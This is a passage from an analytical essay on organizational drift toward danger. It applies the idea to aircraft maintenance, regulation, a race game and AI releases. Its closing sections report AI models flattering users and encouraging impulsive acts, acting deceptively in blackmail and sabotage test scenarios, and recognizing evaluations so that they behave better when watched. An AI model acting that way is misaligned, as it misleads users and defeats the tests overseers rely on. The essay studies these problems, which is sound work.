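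10 / (0.3 − 0.1) = 50 months

Without any counterpressure, the wait would be 10 / 0.3, or about 33 months. Doubling the counterpressure to 0.2 would lengthen it to 100 months. The closer the two forces are to balancing, the more a small increase in counterpressure lengthens the wait.

Random variation does not change the average time to reach the boundary in this simple model, but it spreads the results widely. If practice also wanders up or down by about one unit in a typical month, roughly one organization in five would reach the boundary within two years, although the average time is more than four years. Even if pressure and counterpressure were equal, about 16 percent would reach it within 50 months by chance. An organization that has gone years without an accident may therefore be no better run than one that had an accident early.

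In this example, the margin shrinks at the same average rate whether or not anyone finds an anomaly and reinterprets it. NASA, by contrast, loosened its O-ring standard when damage exceeded what it had previously accepted. The example leaves out the possibility that people notice the danger and turn back, and it treats pressure as constant, which it rarely is.

### What simulation adds

Simulations can include such reactions. In *Dynamic Safety Modelling for Ship Management Performance*, Nizar, Nakamura and colleagues (2022) extended an earlier computer model of Rasmussen's diagram to shipping companies, whose managers work ashore and see little of what crews do. They separated cost and workload, which the earlier model had treated as one boundary, partly because owners save money by sailing without a third mate and leave the remaining officers to find shortcuts.

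Their model places the organization on a single scale, where higher means safer. Safety pressure pushes it up and efficiency pressure pushes it down. Crews also make temporary moves toward danger, called "excursions", which grow when efficiency pressure and workload rise. Like the organizations that Cook and Rasmussen described, the company keeps a warning line short of the real boundary. When an excursion crosses the line harmlessly, safety pressure jumps and practice becomes safer again, but the line moves down. Expectations of efficiency change in a similar way, because managers get used to each saving and start looking for the next.

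The researchers ran two scenarios 100 times each. In the first, managers saw only part of what crews were doing. In the second, they saw the full excursions and took them into account.

| Length of run | Mean accidents, partial view | Mean accidents, full view | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.40 | 0.26 | 35% |
| 4 years | 3.12 | 1.84 | 41% |
| 10 years | 8.56 | 4.99 | 42% |
| 15 years | 13.10 | 7.79 | 41% |

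With a partial view, accidents averaged 0.40 a year in the one-year runs and 0.78 a year in the four-year runs, then levelled off near 0.87. Drift would produce this kind of rise, though some of it may be due to the model starting at an equilibrium. Given how much the runs varied, the difference between the two scenarios could be chance in the first year, but it is too large to be chance over longer periods.

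The figures show only what follows from the model's assumptions. Its quantities are dimensionless, and Nizar and colleagues did not fit it to any company's records. A shipping company that had an accident nearly every year would be unusual. The benefit of a full view also depends on the assumption that managers who learn about shortcuts will protect safety. At Townsend, captains told managers about the doors, and the managers did nothing. The simulation is useful for showing that Rasmussen's description is consistent. Its parts can generate drift and a rising accident rate when written as equations, though other equations might produce the same curve.

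Because the warning line moves, the model also includes something close to Vaughan's mechanism. One way to separate the two accounts would be to fix the line in place and count the remaining accidents, which pressure alone would have caused. Both published scenarios let the line move, so one cannot tell from the results how much of the drift comes from pressure and how much from acceptance.

The simulation takes for granted that efficiency usually wins over safety. *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* (Marais 2005), a doctoral thesis at MIT, argues that this happens because people judge the two goals over different periods. An organization can measure its performance within weeks, but it observes safety only indirectly and over many years. A cut to maintenance therefore looks like a gain when managers review it and may look like a loss a decade later. Over a long enough period, most of the apparent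 conflict between safety and performance disappears, because accidents hurt performance too.

Marais also drew on accidents to describe patterns of feedback that recur in different industries, including complacency, eroding safety, and safety fixes with harmful side effects. Marais developed a separate set for NASA from histories of the *Challenger* and *Columbia* accidents. These patterns give an investigator ideas about where to look.

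### Dekker's drift into failure

The best-known attempt to join the two accounts is "drift into failure", which the safety researcher Sidney Dekker defines in *Why we need new accident models* as a slow movement of operations toward the edge of their safety envelope. He takes from Rasmussen the idea that scarcity and competition drive this movement by influencing the many small trade-offs people make every day. He takes from Vaughan the idea that each successful departure becomes the starting point for the next.

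Dekker's main example is Alaska Airlines flight 261, an MD-80 airliner that crashed off California in 2000. A large screw, called the jackscrew, turned in a nut to move the aircraft's horizontal tail up and down. Without enough grease, the nut's thread wore away until it no longer held the screw. When the manufacturer launched the MD-80's predecessor, it recommended greasing the assembly every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline was greasing it about every 2,550 hours.

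| Year | Change in the maintenance plan | Hours between greasings |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Greasing at every second "B check" | 700 |
| 1987 | B checks moved from every 350 hours to every 500 | 1,000 |
| 1988 | B checks abolished; greasing at every eighth "A check" | 1,000 |
| 1991 | A checks moved from every 125 hours to every 150 | 1,200 |
| 1994 | A checks moved to every 200 hours | 1,600 |
| 1996 | Greasing moved to a separate schedule, every eight months | about 2,550 |

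Committees of manufacturers, airlines and regulators shaped the maintenance standards, and Dekker stresses that nobody broke a rule. He explains the direction of the drift by an imbalance in feedback. An airline knows at once how many hangar hours it has saved, but it cannot measure what it has "borrowed from safety". If the aircraft lands safely, the decision to save those hours looks like a good one.

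Incident reports did not help either, because the mechanics had no reason to report conditions that were normal for the job. They greased the assembly at night from a raised basket, sometimes in the rain, reaching through panels barely large enough for one hand. Dekker concludes that in very safe industries, normal work precedes an accident, rather than a series of incidents. If he is right, a company could have an excellent reporting system and still miss its own drift.

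Rasmussen and Vaughan explain different parts of this history. The increases of 1987, 1991 and 1994 came from lengthening a whole package of checks, so the people who approved them did not have to assess the jackscrew itself. This is migration under cost pressure, as Rasmussen describes, even though it happened in steps and left a full set of approved documents. Vaughan's account better fits the handling of wear, because there people saw a warning sign and judged it acceptable. After only a year of flights with the earlier aircraft, the manufacturer heard that threads were wearing faster than predicted, and it recommended regularly measuring the looseness between nut and screw. In 1997 mechanics measured 0.040 inches of looseness on the accident aircraft, the permitted maximum. Six days later, after another check had given a more favourable result, the airline returned the aircraft to service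 without replacing the parts.

Merging the accounts makes this difference hard to see. If the greasing interval grew because hangar time was expensive, it would have kept growing even if nobody had looked at the thread. If it grew because people had concluded from safe flights that the screw needed less grease, one bad measurement might have stopped it. "Drift into failure" covers both possibilities, so it can describe the outcome without identifying the cause. Dekker was less interested in separating them than in replacing the view that accidents come from broken parts and isolated errors, and the combined idea serves that purpose well. It is less useful to someone who has to decide whether to examine a company's budget or its engineers' reasoning.

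### The problem of hindsight

Critics can object that drift becomes visible only after an accident has shown where the boundary was. Before 6 March 1987, an observer at Zeebrugge would have seen a busy ferry company with tight schedules, much like others. Cook and Rasmussen acknowledged part of the problem when they wrote that people may unintentionally cross their own warning line because they are unsure where they stand. *Drifting into failure (2014)*, a review of theories of how accidents develop, starts from the view that risk grows essentially unrecognised for a long time before an accident. If no one can recognise the risk at the time, it is hard to see how anyone could check a claim of drift before the accident.

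A related complaint is that the model fits too many cases. Nearly every organization faces cost pressure, and nearly every investigator can find a precaution that somebody relaxed. Rasmussen supported his argument with court reports on disasters, which do not cover companies that economized in the same way and came to no harm. His belief that something else would have triggered the accident if the doors had been closed is even harder to test, because no one can rerun the company's history. The model can explain every accident afterwards and also allows for long periods of drift without one, so it has not yet predicted anything.

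Rasmussen's defenders have a good reply to the first objection. The model also predicts the direction of drift, which people can measure without knowing where the boundary lies. The airline's greasing intervals were on paper years before the crash, and anyone who had plotted them would have seen that they only got longer. A ferry company could likewise record how many minutes its crews have between the end of loading and departure, or how often an officer sees the doors close. The prediction is also falsifiable, since it would be wrong if precautions under steady cost pressure tightened as often as they loosened.

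The boundary is sometimes better known than the objection implies. Naval architects can calculate how a ferry behaves with water on its vehicle deck, and the jackscrew had a wear limit in thousandths of an inch. In such cases the organization did not know how close it had come to a limit that somebody had already worked out. People outside the daily routine may supply some of that knowledge. *Sailing Too Close to the Wind?* proposes using patients' reports to find drift in hospitals before it causes serious harm. Patients have not spent years getting used to a ward's shortcuts, although they may also complain about harmless departures from routine.

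These replies support only part of the theory. A longer greasing interval is evidence that practice moved, but not necessarily toward danger. The manufacturer's first recommendation may have been too cautious, in which case some of the extensions could have been reasonable learning. Measurements of the thread over the years could have settled the question, but, as Dekker notes, nobody required the mechanics to keep them, and the manufacturer had shown no interest in seeing them.

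## Experiments and company data on near misses and pressure

The two mechanisms are hard to separate using accident histories, because NASA and Alaska Airlines were each finding damage and saving time in the same years. Researchers have separated them better by comparing people or organizations that differ mainly in one respect. Some studies varied what people knew about an earlier near miss to see whether it changed how they judged a danger. Others compared companies and regulators under more and less pressure.

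### Near misses

A near miss is an event in which chance helps avert a failure, as when a shuttle returned safely with a burned O-ring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, suspected that organizations learn little from near misses because they count them as successes. They asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. The manager's ratings were similar for the near miss and the success, and differed significantly only for the failure.

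That study measured how people judge a manager, not how they judge a danger. The next experiments came closer to Vaughan's cycle, in which people survive an anomaly and then tolerate more. In one, according to the Dillon and Tinsley supplement, all participants saw the same data on failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. In another task, students entered a mission's daily operations, could look up estimates of wheel damage and played for payoffs. People who knew of near misses tended to choose the riskier option because the risk felt lower to them.

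They had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of failure. Dillon and Tinsley speculate that people feel risk through associations but estimate probability by applying rules. If so, a company that asks its engineers for a failure probability every year could get the same figure each time and not notice that they had become more willing to proceed.

Feeling safer after a near miss might still be sensible, since surviving a risk is some evidence that it is small, but that evidence is easy to overrate. In an invented example, a design is equally likely to be sound or flawed. A sound design comes back damaged from 1 percent of flights and never fails. A flawed one comes back damaged from 20 percent and fails on 2 percent, so the chance of failure on the first flight is 1 percent. If people learn only that the first flight returned, they should lower their estimate for the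 next flight to 0.99 percent. If they also learn that it returned damaged, they should be 95 percent sure that the design is flawed (20/21), which raises the estimate to 1.9 percent. People who ignore the damage would therefore be very slightly reassured by a flight that should alarm them.

In a follow-up study, *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people can be led to see a near miss in either of two ways. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those who could recognize it as a disaster that almost happened became more willing to protect themselves. The pattern held for household evacuation before a hurricane, Caribbean cruises in hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

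Expertise alone does little to stop people from being reassured by a near miss. Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes related studies by the same three researchers, in which professional risk experts and members of the public acted less protectively after a near miss involving a flood or a possible hurricane. Temperament may matter too. Later researchers call the two readings of a near miss "resilient" and "vulnerable", and *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures which one a person tends toward.

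Both readings were present at Thiokol, where managers treated the damage from the cold flight of January 1985 as an acceptable risk and Boisjoly came to see it as a warning. The experiments help explain how competent people could disagree about the same burned rings. They do not explain why one reading prevailed, because the participants had no superiors to persuade and no reporting lines to pass a warning through. An article on PreventionWeb, a website about disaster risk, leaves for future research the question of which experience dominates when decision-makers who have had a reassuring near miss discuss the risk with others who have had an alarming one.

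Leaders' priorities seem to influence whether people recognize a near miss. The engineering magazine Design World reported on a study of NASA co-written by Peter Madsen, a business professor at Brigham Young University. People at NASA recognized more near misses when leaders stressed safety relative to goals such as efficiency, and when they stressed a project's significance. Pressure may therefore do some of its harm by changing how people interpret near misses, an effect that an experiment can't detect if it varies only the near miss.

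### Earnings forecasts and injuries

Stock-market analysts forecast what a company will earn each quarter, and investors can react badly to a small shortfall. eBay's share price fell 22 percent after the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied whether this pressure affects factory and warehouse workers.

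Caskey and Ozel matched company accounts with workplace injury records that the US safety regulator collected between 2002 and 2011. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives the sample as 868 firms and more than 35,000 observations, each covering one workplace in one year. Caskey and Ozel left out financial firms and regulated companies, and sorted the rest into four groups by earnings: those that beat the forecast by more than two cents a share, those that met it or beat it by up to two cents, those that just missed it, and those that missed it by a lot. Firms that met the forecast or beat it by up to two cents are the most likely to have strained to reach it.

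The median workplace in that group had 4.24 injuries per 100 employees, against 3.69 in the others. After Caskey and Ozel controlled for other differences, the gap was between 5 and 15 percent, depending on the analysis. Injuries were more common where these firms had cut discretionary spending, which includes oversight and training, and where each employee was producing more. A 10 percent rise in output per employee was associated with about 1 percent more injuries. Discretionary spending is only a rough measure of safety spending, which companies do not report separately.

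Rasmussen's gradients predict this pattern and also that counterpressure should weaken it, which it did. Among the firms that met or just beat their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 percent lower in workplaces with a large union presence, and 4.8 percent lower in states where workers' compensation insurance costs employers more. Firms that relied on government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record, also had fewer injuries.

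One weakness of the comparison is that it groups firms by their results, although the pressure came earlier. Managers who missed a forecast by a cent had presumably tried just as hard, yet their firms are in the comparison group. Some firms may also have met the forecast because they skimped on safety. Skimping would then still cause injuries, but the gap between the groups would be a poor measure of the effect of pressure.

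The data also cannot show what managers were thinking, because three different explanations would produce the same injury records. The researchers have suggested two of them. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), Caskey and Ozel wrote of managers and employees "overlooking safety" while they chased a target, which is close to migration. But in *Managers may compromise safety due to earnings expectations, study say* (2017), Ozel said of managers that "sometimes they might decide to risk injuries", which would be deliberate acceptance of a known risk. The third possibility, which Vaughan's account would suggest, is that people at a plant had stopped regarding the rush as dangerous after several rushed quarters without serious harm.

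On Rasmussen's account, drift should slow when the pressure lifts. UCLA Anderson Review describes a 2020 study of companies that private-equity firms had bought and taken off the stock market, which freed them from quarterly forecasts. Their safety records improved over the next two years. This fits Rasmussen's account, but the new owners usually plan to resell the company and want a clean record to show buyers, so they may also have added counterpressure.

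Injury data from real companies with hierarchies are better evidence about a large organization than data from any laboratory task. But a company guarding against a rare disaster doesn't have the yearly counts that managers get for workplace injuries, which are common.

### Drug-review deadlines

Before 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limits for reviewing new drugs. Congress then let it charge drug companies fees, which paid for more staff, and in return the agency accepted deadlines. The deadlines are now six months for urgent drugs and ten months for most others.

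In March 2008 the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and two colleagues published a study of these deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They compared drugs that the FDA approved shortly before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They counted how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on a US drug label. They first reported 14 percent for the near-deadline drugs and 3 percent for the others. The FDA found errors in the data, and Carpenter admitted leaving out four or five warnings, though he said the agency's own records had gaps too. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the corrected results for 1993 to 2005 showed serious safety problems in 15 percent of 88 near-deadline drugs and 5 percent of 226 others.

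A difference that large would rarely arise by chance. But the percentages represent only about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so a few corrections can change the result a lot. The correction reduced the implied likelihood of near-deadline drugs causing trouble from nearly five times that of the comparison group to three times.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the analysis over a longer period and again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. They suggest that the harm comes late in a review, when staff settle the wording of the label and the plan for managing a drug's risks. They also say an agency might accept lower quality because everyone can see a missed deadline and Congress can punish it quickly by cutting funds,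 whereas the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Dekker described the same imbalance in aircraft maintenance.

The FDA economist Clark Nardinelli, who had answered the first study, also co-wrote a reply to the second. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argue that Carpenter's group left out obvious confounding variables and used data with several clear errors. After cleaning the data and adding variables, they found that the link between deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. The confounding objection is serious because drugs with worrying side effects may take longer to review, which would put more of them close to the deadline even if the rush did no harm.

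Calendar dates avoid part of this problem, because a drug's risks don't depend on the month. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021), in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, found that regulators approve more drugs in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64 percent of approvals came in December, compared with about 8 percent if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved just before these informal deadlines had more adverse effects, including hospitalizations and deaths, and the link was strongest for the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

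Staff still choose which files to finish before the holidays, so the comparison is not a true experiment. But confounding is a less plausible explanation when the same pattern appears in several countries and at several points in the calendar. The results also broaden the idea of production pressure, because Cohen and colleagues found surges that explicit quotas and incentives could not explain. They think regulators were rushing to meet internal benchmarks. A company could therefore relax its official schedule and still have staff who hurry to finish before the end of the year.

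Like the injury records, the regulators' data don't show what people believed. A reviewer who approves a drug on 30 December may know that the label needs more work, or may have approved many similar labels without trouble and believe that this one is good enough.

### A race between two players

Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han built a game to study rivalry, a kind of pressure that companies cannot schedule. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, pairs of people recruited online played companies developing a technology. In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe and unsafe development. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also earned more points immediately. Against a rival who chose safe development, an unsafe move earned 2.4 points and a safe move earned 1.

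The game ran for at least five rounds, and after each further round it had a 20 percent chance of ending. The player who was ahead then won 100 points, or the two split the prize if they were tied. But a winner who had made unsafe moves could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60 percent group who had chosen unsafe in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk.

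These rules strongly reward a small amount of danger. The table gives one player's expected points in a game of nine rounds, the average length under the rules.

| Choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always safe | 59.0 | 59.0 | 59.0 |
| One unsafe move, rival always safe | 109.2 | 103.0 | 99.4 |
| Always unsafe, rival always safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
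| Both always unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |

A single unsafe move against a safe rival wins the whole prize instead of half, and even in the most dangerous group it raises the risk of losing everything by only 10 percentage points.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and both failed. Players facing a maximum risk of 90 percent chose the unsafe option about as often as those facing 60 percent, and a separate test of each person's appetite for risk did not predict what they did in the race. After seeing the first results, the researchers added the 10 percent group, which chose the unsafe option more often than the other two.

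The findings about rivalry come from exploratory analyses devised after those failures, covering 2,888 decisions by 338 participants from the second round onward. In one analysis, the odds that a player would choose unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. When the researchers let the effects of past moves and race position depend on one another, the figure was about 1.9 for a player who had just played safe and was at an average position in the race. In the type of analysis they had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout, the figure was about 1.3 and not quite statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.057).

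The evidence for the result in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just played safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe next, but this was significant only if the analysis also included each player's first move (p = 0.048, against 0.11 without it). Among players who had just made an unsafe move, those in front were estimated to be slightly more likely to make another. Players who chose unsafe in the first round, before they had any rival's move to respond to, also tended to keep choosing it.

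The race has a more basic limit as evidence about pressure, because every player had a rival and the same prize to chase, leaving no comparison group without competition. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn that each player's choice depends on the whole history of the game, so the link between one move and the next is an association and may not be causal.

A company differs from a player in ways that could make it more or less cautious. It has staff who can object, a reputation to lose and regulators to satisfy, all of which might restrain it. But players bore all the consequences of their own setbacks, while much of the harm from a company's dangerous release may fall on other people. Players could also see their accumulated risk on the screen. Companies rarely know theirs so exactly, which makes it easier for them to persuade themselves that it is small.

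### Each mechanism without the other

The evidence for reinterpretation is cleaner than the evidence for pressure. In Dillon and Tinsley's experiment, people who read a paragraph about near misses were more willing to take a risk than people who did not, although both groups had the same data on failures. Greater pressure on one group cannot explain the difference. The experiment tested only one step in Vaughan's cycle, in which a near miss leads an individual to make a riskier choice. It did not follow a group over several years to see whether such choices became a standard that the group kept loosening.

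Players in the race chose the unsafe option even though they knew the risk and had experienced no near miss, so people can take dangerous options without first coming to see them as normal. This only partly supports the pressure explanation, because all the players were competing and the race does not show how much the competition affected their choices. The earnings and deadline studies compare higher and lower pressure, and together they make it likely that pressure reduces safety in real organizations. However, they cannot rule out that managers and reviewers had also grown used to the risk, so nobody has yet isolated the effect of pressure as well as Dillon and Tinsley isolated the effect of a near miss.

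## AI releases with shortened or inconclusive safety tests

AI companies release new models every few months, and outsiders can often find out how long the testers had and what the company did with the results. This information allows a rougher version of the comparison researchers made with drug approvals. In some releases the testers had too little time, and in others they finished the test but the result no longer settled whether the model was safe.

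### From months to days

In spring 2024, GPT-4o gave OpenAI its first big chance to apply its new safety framework. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in the Sun Journal. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, which summarizes the Post's findings, adds that leaders had set a launch date in May, members of the safety team felt pressure to meet it, and the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one source told the Post. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, a spokesman admitted that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that the company had cut corners.

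According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, more than 100 outside "red teamers" (people who try to provoke harmful behaviour) worked on successive versions of the model from early March to late June. Some of their work therefore came before the rushed week, and some came after the model's public release.

The release of GPT-4o is an almost pure case of production pressure. OpenAI set the release date first and made the tests fit it, and no surprising fault had led anyone to rethink how much testing was enough. The employees who complained had not come to see a one-week test as normal. However, staff expected the model to pass, which may have made the short test easier to defend.

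In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short safety tests had become common at OpenAI. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers sometimes had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, because OpenAI was competing with Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI. One current tester called the schedule reckless.

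The direction of the change and its reported cause both fit Rasmussen's account. Vaughan's could still explain how one-week testing went from an emergency measure to a routine one, because GPT-4o launched after a one-week test and no catastrophe followed. But no published decision cites that launch as grounds for testing later models quickly, and the testers had not accepted the new schedule. If a standard loosened, it was among the people who set the dates. There may also have been some structural secrecy, since one former employee described OpenAI's safety procedures as so siloed that it was hard to tell what the company had promised or whether anyone had done it.

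Testing time is a crude measure of care because it can fall for innocent reasons. Automated tests can run thousands of questions through a model overnight, which human testers could not do in weeks. Many releases are also modest revisions of an existing model, so testers can concentrate on what has changed. But City AM's article also reports a claim by researchers inside OpenAI that the company no longer tested rigorously for risks such as help with biological weapons. Neither reason accounts for that claim, which is about what the tests covered as well as how fast they ran.

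### Late and missing safety documents

OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) contains a fixed standard: the company could deploy a model only if it rated the remaining risk "medium" or lower. But OpenAI published this safety report on 8 August 2024, nearly three months after the launch, so customers were using the model before they could read how the company had applied that standard.

Three AI releases in 2025 drew complaints that the company had not published safety documentation at launch. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published a model card about three weeks later, explaining the delay by saying that the first version was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published a model card in August. Before the card was published, an adviser to xAI said that the company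 had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but outsiders could not see the results.

A company that publishes late may still have finished every test before launch. In their explanations, Google and OpenAI each put the release in a category to which the usual practice did not apply, so they could skip or postpone the document without changing their standards. NASA needed a signed waiver to fly without a backup seal, but a company that can call a widely used model "experimental" needs no waiver and leaves no record of an exception that anyone could count later. No anomaly prompted these omissions. They saved effort in the weeks around a launch, the kind of small local saving that Rasmussen described.

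### Testing times in 2026

Information about 2026 comes mostly from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and from the outside organizations that test them. These include the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, and METR, an independent group that studies, among other things, how far AI can automate AI research. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, used here as a baseline, reports that two outside testers sent summaries of their first findings "on fairly short notice".

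| Model | Release | Outside testing before release |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI had access from 22 September, a week before release |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June 2026 | METR ran 38 of its hardest software tasks and a research task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September 2026 | METR had access for 10 business days; UK AISI did not receive the model |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | METR recorded its observations on 23 September; UK AISI tested a pre-release version |

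The time allowed to outside testers did not shrink steadily. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic had bypassed the institute for the first time, but the institute was testing again by the next version. For Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) recorded its findings almost seven weeks before the release, but the extra time meant testing an early snapshot that could still change. Before the release, METR also published a separate assessment of AI research at Anthropic, for which it had much more internal information.

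The table does not show how long Anthropic's own staff had for testing, so it cannot establish whether the trend the Financial Times described at OpenAI has continued. Anthropic did publish its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 promptly. The document is more than 200 pages long and is dated the day of the release.

Both companies also slowed down at times. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying a model called Astra because hackers might use it to overwhelm human defenders. Anthropic had stopped testing its own models on cybersecurity problems after disclosing breaches in July. These decisions came soon after serious incidents, including the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. Cook and Rasmussen's model predicts that companies will slow down after such incidents, and that the effect will fade.

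Access to a model for ten days is also of limited use if the tests are too easy. METR could not set an upper limit on what Mythos 5 could do, because the model succeeded on some tasks that no public model METR had evaluated had solved. More days would have helped only if METR had also had harder tasks. METR concluded that the model was probably unable to fully automate long research projects, based partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member.

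### The update that flattered users

OpenAI has given an unusually full account of one release that went wrong. On 24 April 2025 it began rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic, and it finished the rollout the next day. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong and had changed the model's system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

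OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) sets out the evidence that the company had before the launch.

| Source of evidence | Before the launch |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of behaviour and ability | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Expert testers talking to the model | Some thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the launch process |

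OpenAI then considered withholding an update because of testers' subjective impressions, even though its measured results were good. The company released the update and later called that the wrong decision.

The favourable measurements were weaker evidence than they seemed. People tend to like being agreed with, so a trial that asks whether users like a model may give a flattering model a high score. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and OpenAI believes those ratings probably made the model more agreeable. Users' approval was therefore partly a result of the fault. The automated tests didn't help either, because results in mathematics or coding don't measure flattery.

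OpenAI's testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly when NASA asked him to quantify his worry before the *Challenger* launch, because the company had no measurement that could have confirmed their unease. In practice, the burden of proof fell on those who doubted the update. The comparison is unfair to OpenAI in some respects. Boisjoly had named a specific danger and argued for delay, whereas none of the testers had explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI could also withdraw its update within days.

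Neither account of drift fits the whole episode. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the review does not describe an earlier flattering version that the company examined and accepted, as Vaughan's cycle would require. The review also does not mention a deadline, although a company reviewing its own decision might not. Rasmussen's account of the *Herald* better matches how the fault arose. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, and it suspects that together they weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery.

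OpenAI's choice of which tests could block a launch also mattered. Those tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, while OpenAI used tests for faults such as deception mainly to track progress. After the episode, it promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is people's impressions and the measurements look good. The finding led OpenAI to adopt a tighter standard, the opposite of what normalization of deviance produces.

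### Models that recognize a test

A safety test can also lose its value if the model recognizes it as a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of real situations but always behaves well when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 20 percent of tests, testers will see misbehaviour in 8 percent of all tests. If a later version recognizes 80 percent, they will see it in only 2 percent. The model would appear four times safer, although its behaviour in real use had not changed.

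Anthropic has published more about this problem than most companies. Its system card for Sonnet 4.5 includes results from UK AISI and from Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests for deception. Fortune (2025) reported a third measurement from the same release. For Mythos 5.2, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the figures in the system card, and *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives a result from UK AISI. Each row of the table uses a different measure, so figures are comparable only within a row.

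| Model and tester | What the tester counted | Rate | Earlier models | Conclusion drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, UK AISI | Unprompted remarks about being in a test, across artificial scenarios | 16.6% | Sonnet 4: 3.5%; Opus 4.1: 1.6% | The problem will matter more in future studies |
| Sonnet 4.5, Apollo Research | Unambiguous references to being tested | 58% | Opus 4.1: 22% | Recognition may partly explain the low rate of deception |
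| Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic | Transcripts of an automated audit with such remarks | about 13% | – | Tests urgently need more realism, but the safety assessment stands |
| Mythos 5.2, Anthropic | Audit transcripts in which the model's internal signals link recognition to a choice it made | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% | Recognition affects confidence in the model's safety |
| Mythos 5.2, UK AISI | Episodes of one pre-release test in which the model considered whether it was under evaluation | 96% | – | Models sometimes act differently when watched |

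UK AISI warned that its 2025 percentages were useful only for comparing models, because it had designed the scenarios to bring out this behaviour. Sonnet 4.5 was readier than earlier models to mention that it might be in a test, but UK AISI found that it was no better than they were at telling tests from real use when asked directly.

Recognizing that it was being tested affected how Sonnet 4.5 behaved. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal signals associated with this recognition. The model then mentioned testing less often and in some cases misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as its predecessors. This experiment is the best evidence that Sonnet 4.5's improvement was partly real, because it could have shown otherwise.

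Running more tests does not solve the problem. Anthropic gave Sonnet 4.5 about 52,000 prompts from scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, sabotage or similar acts, and it acted deceptively twice. With so many trials, the low rate is unlikely to be due to chance, but if the model recognized every scenario as a test, all 52,000 results share the same flaw. Anthropic decided not to report full results from these scenarios for its next model, Haiku 4.5, because it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real situations, according to a passage Willison quotes from that model's system card.

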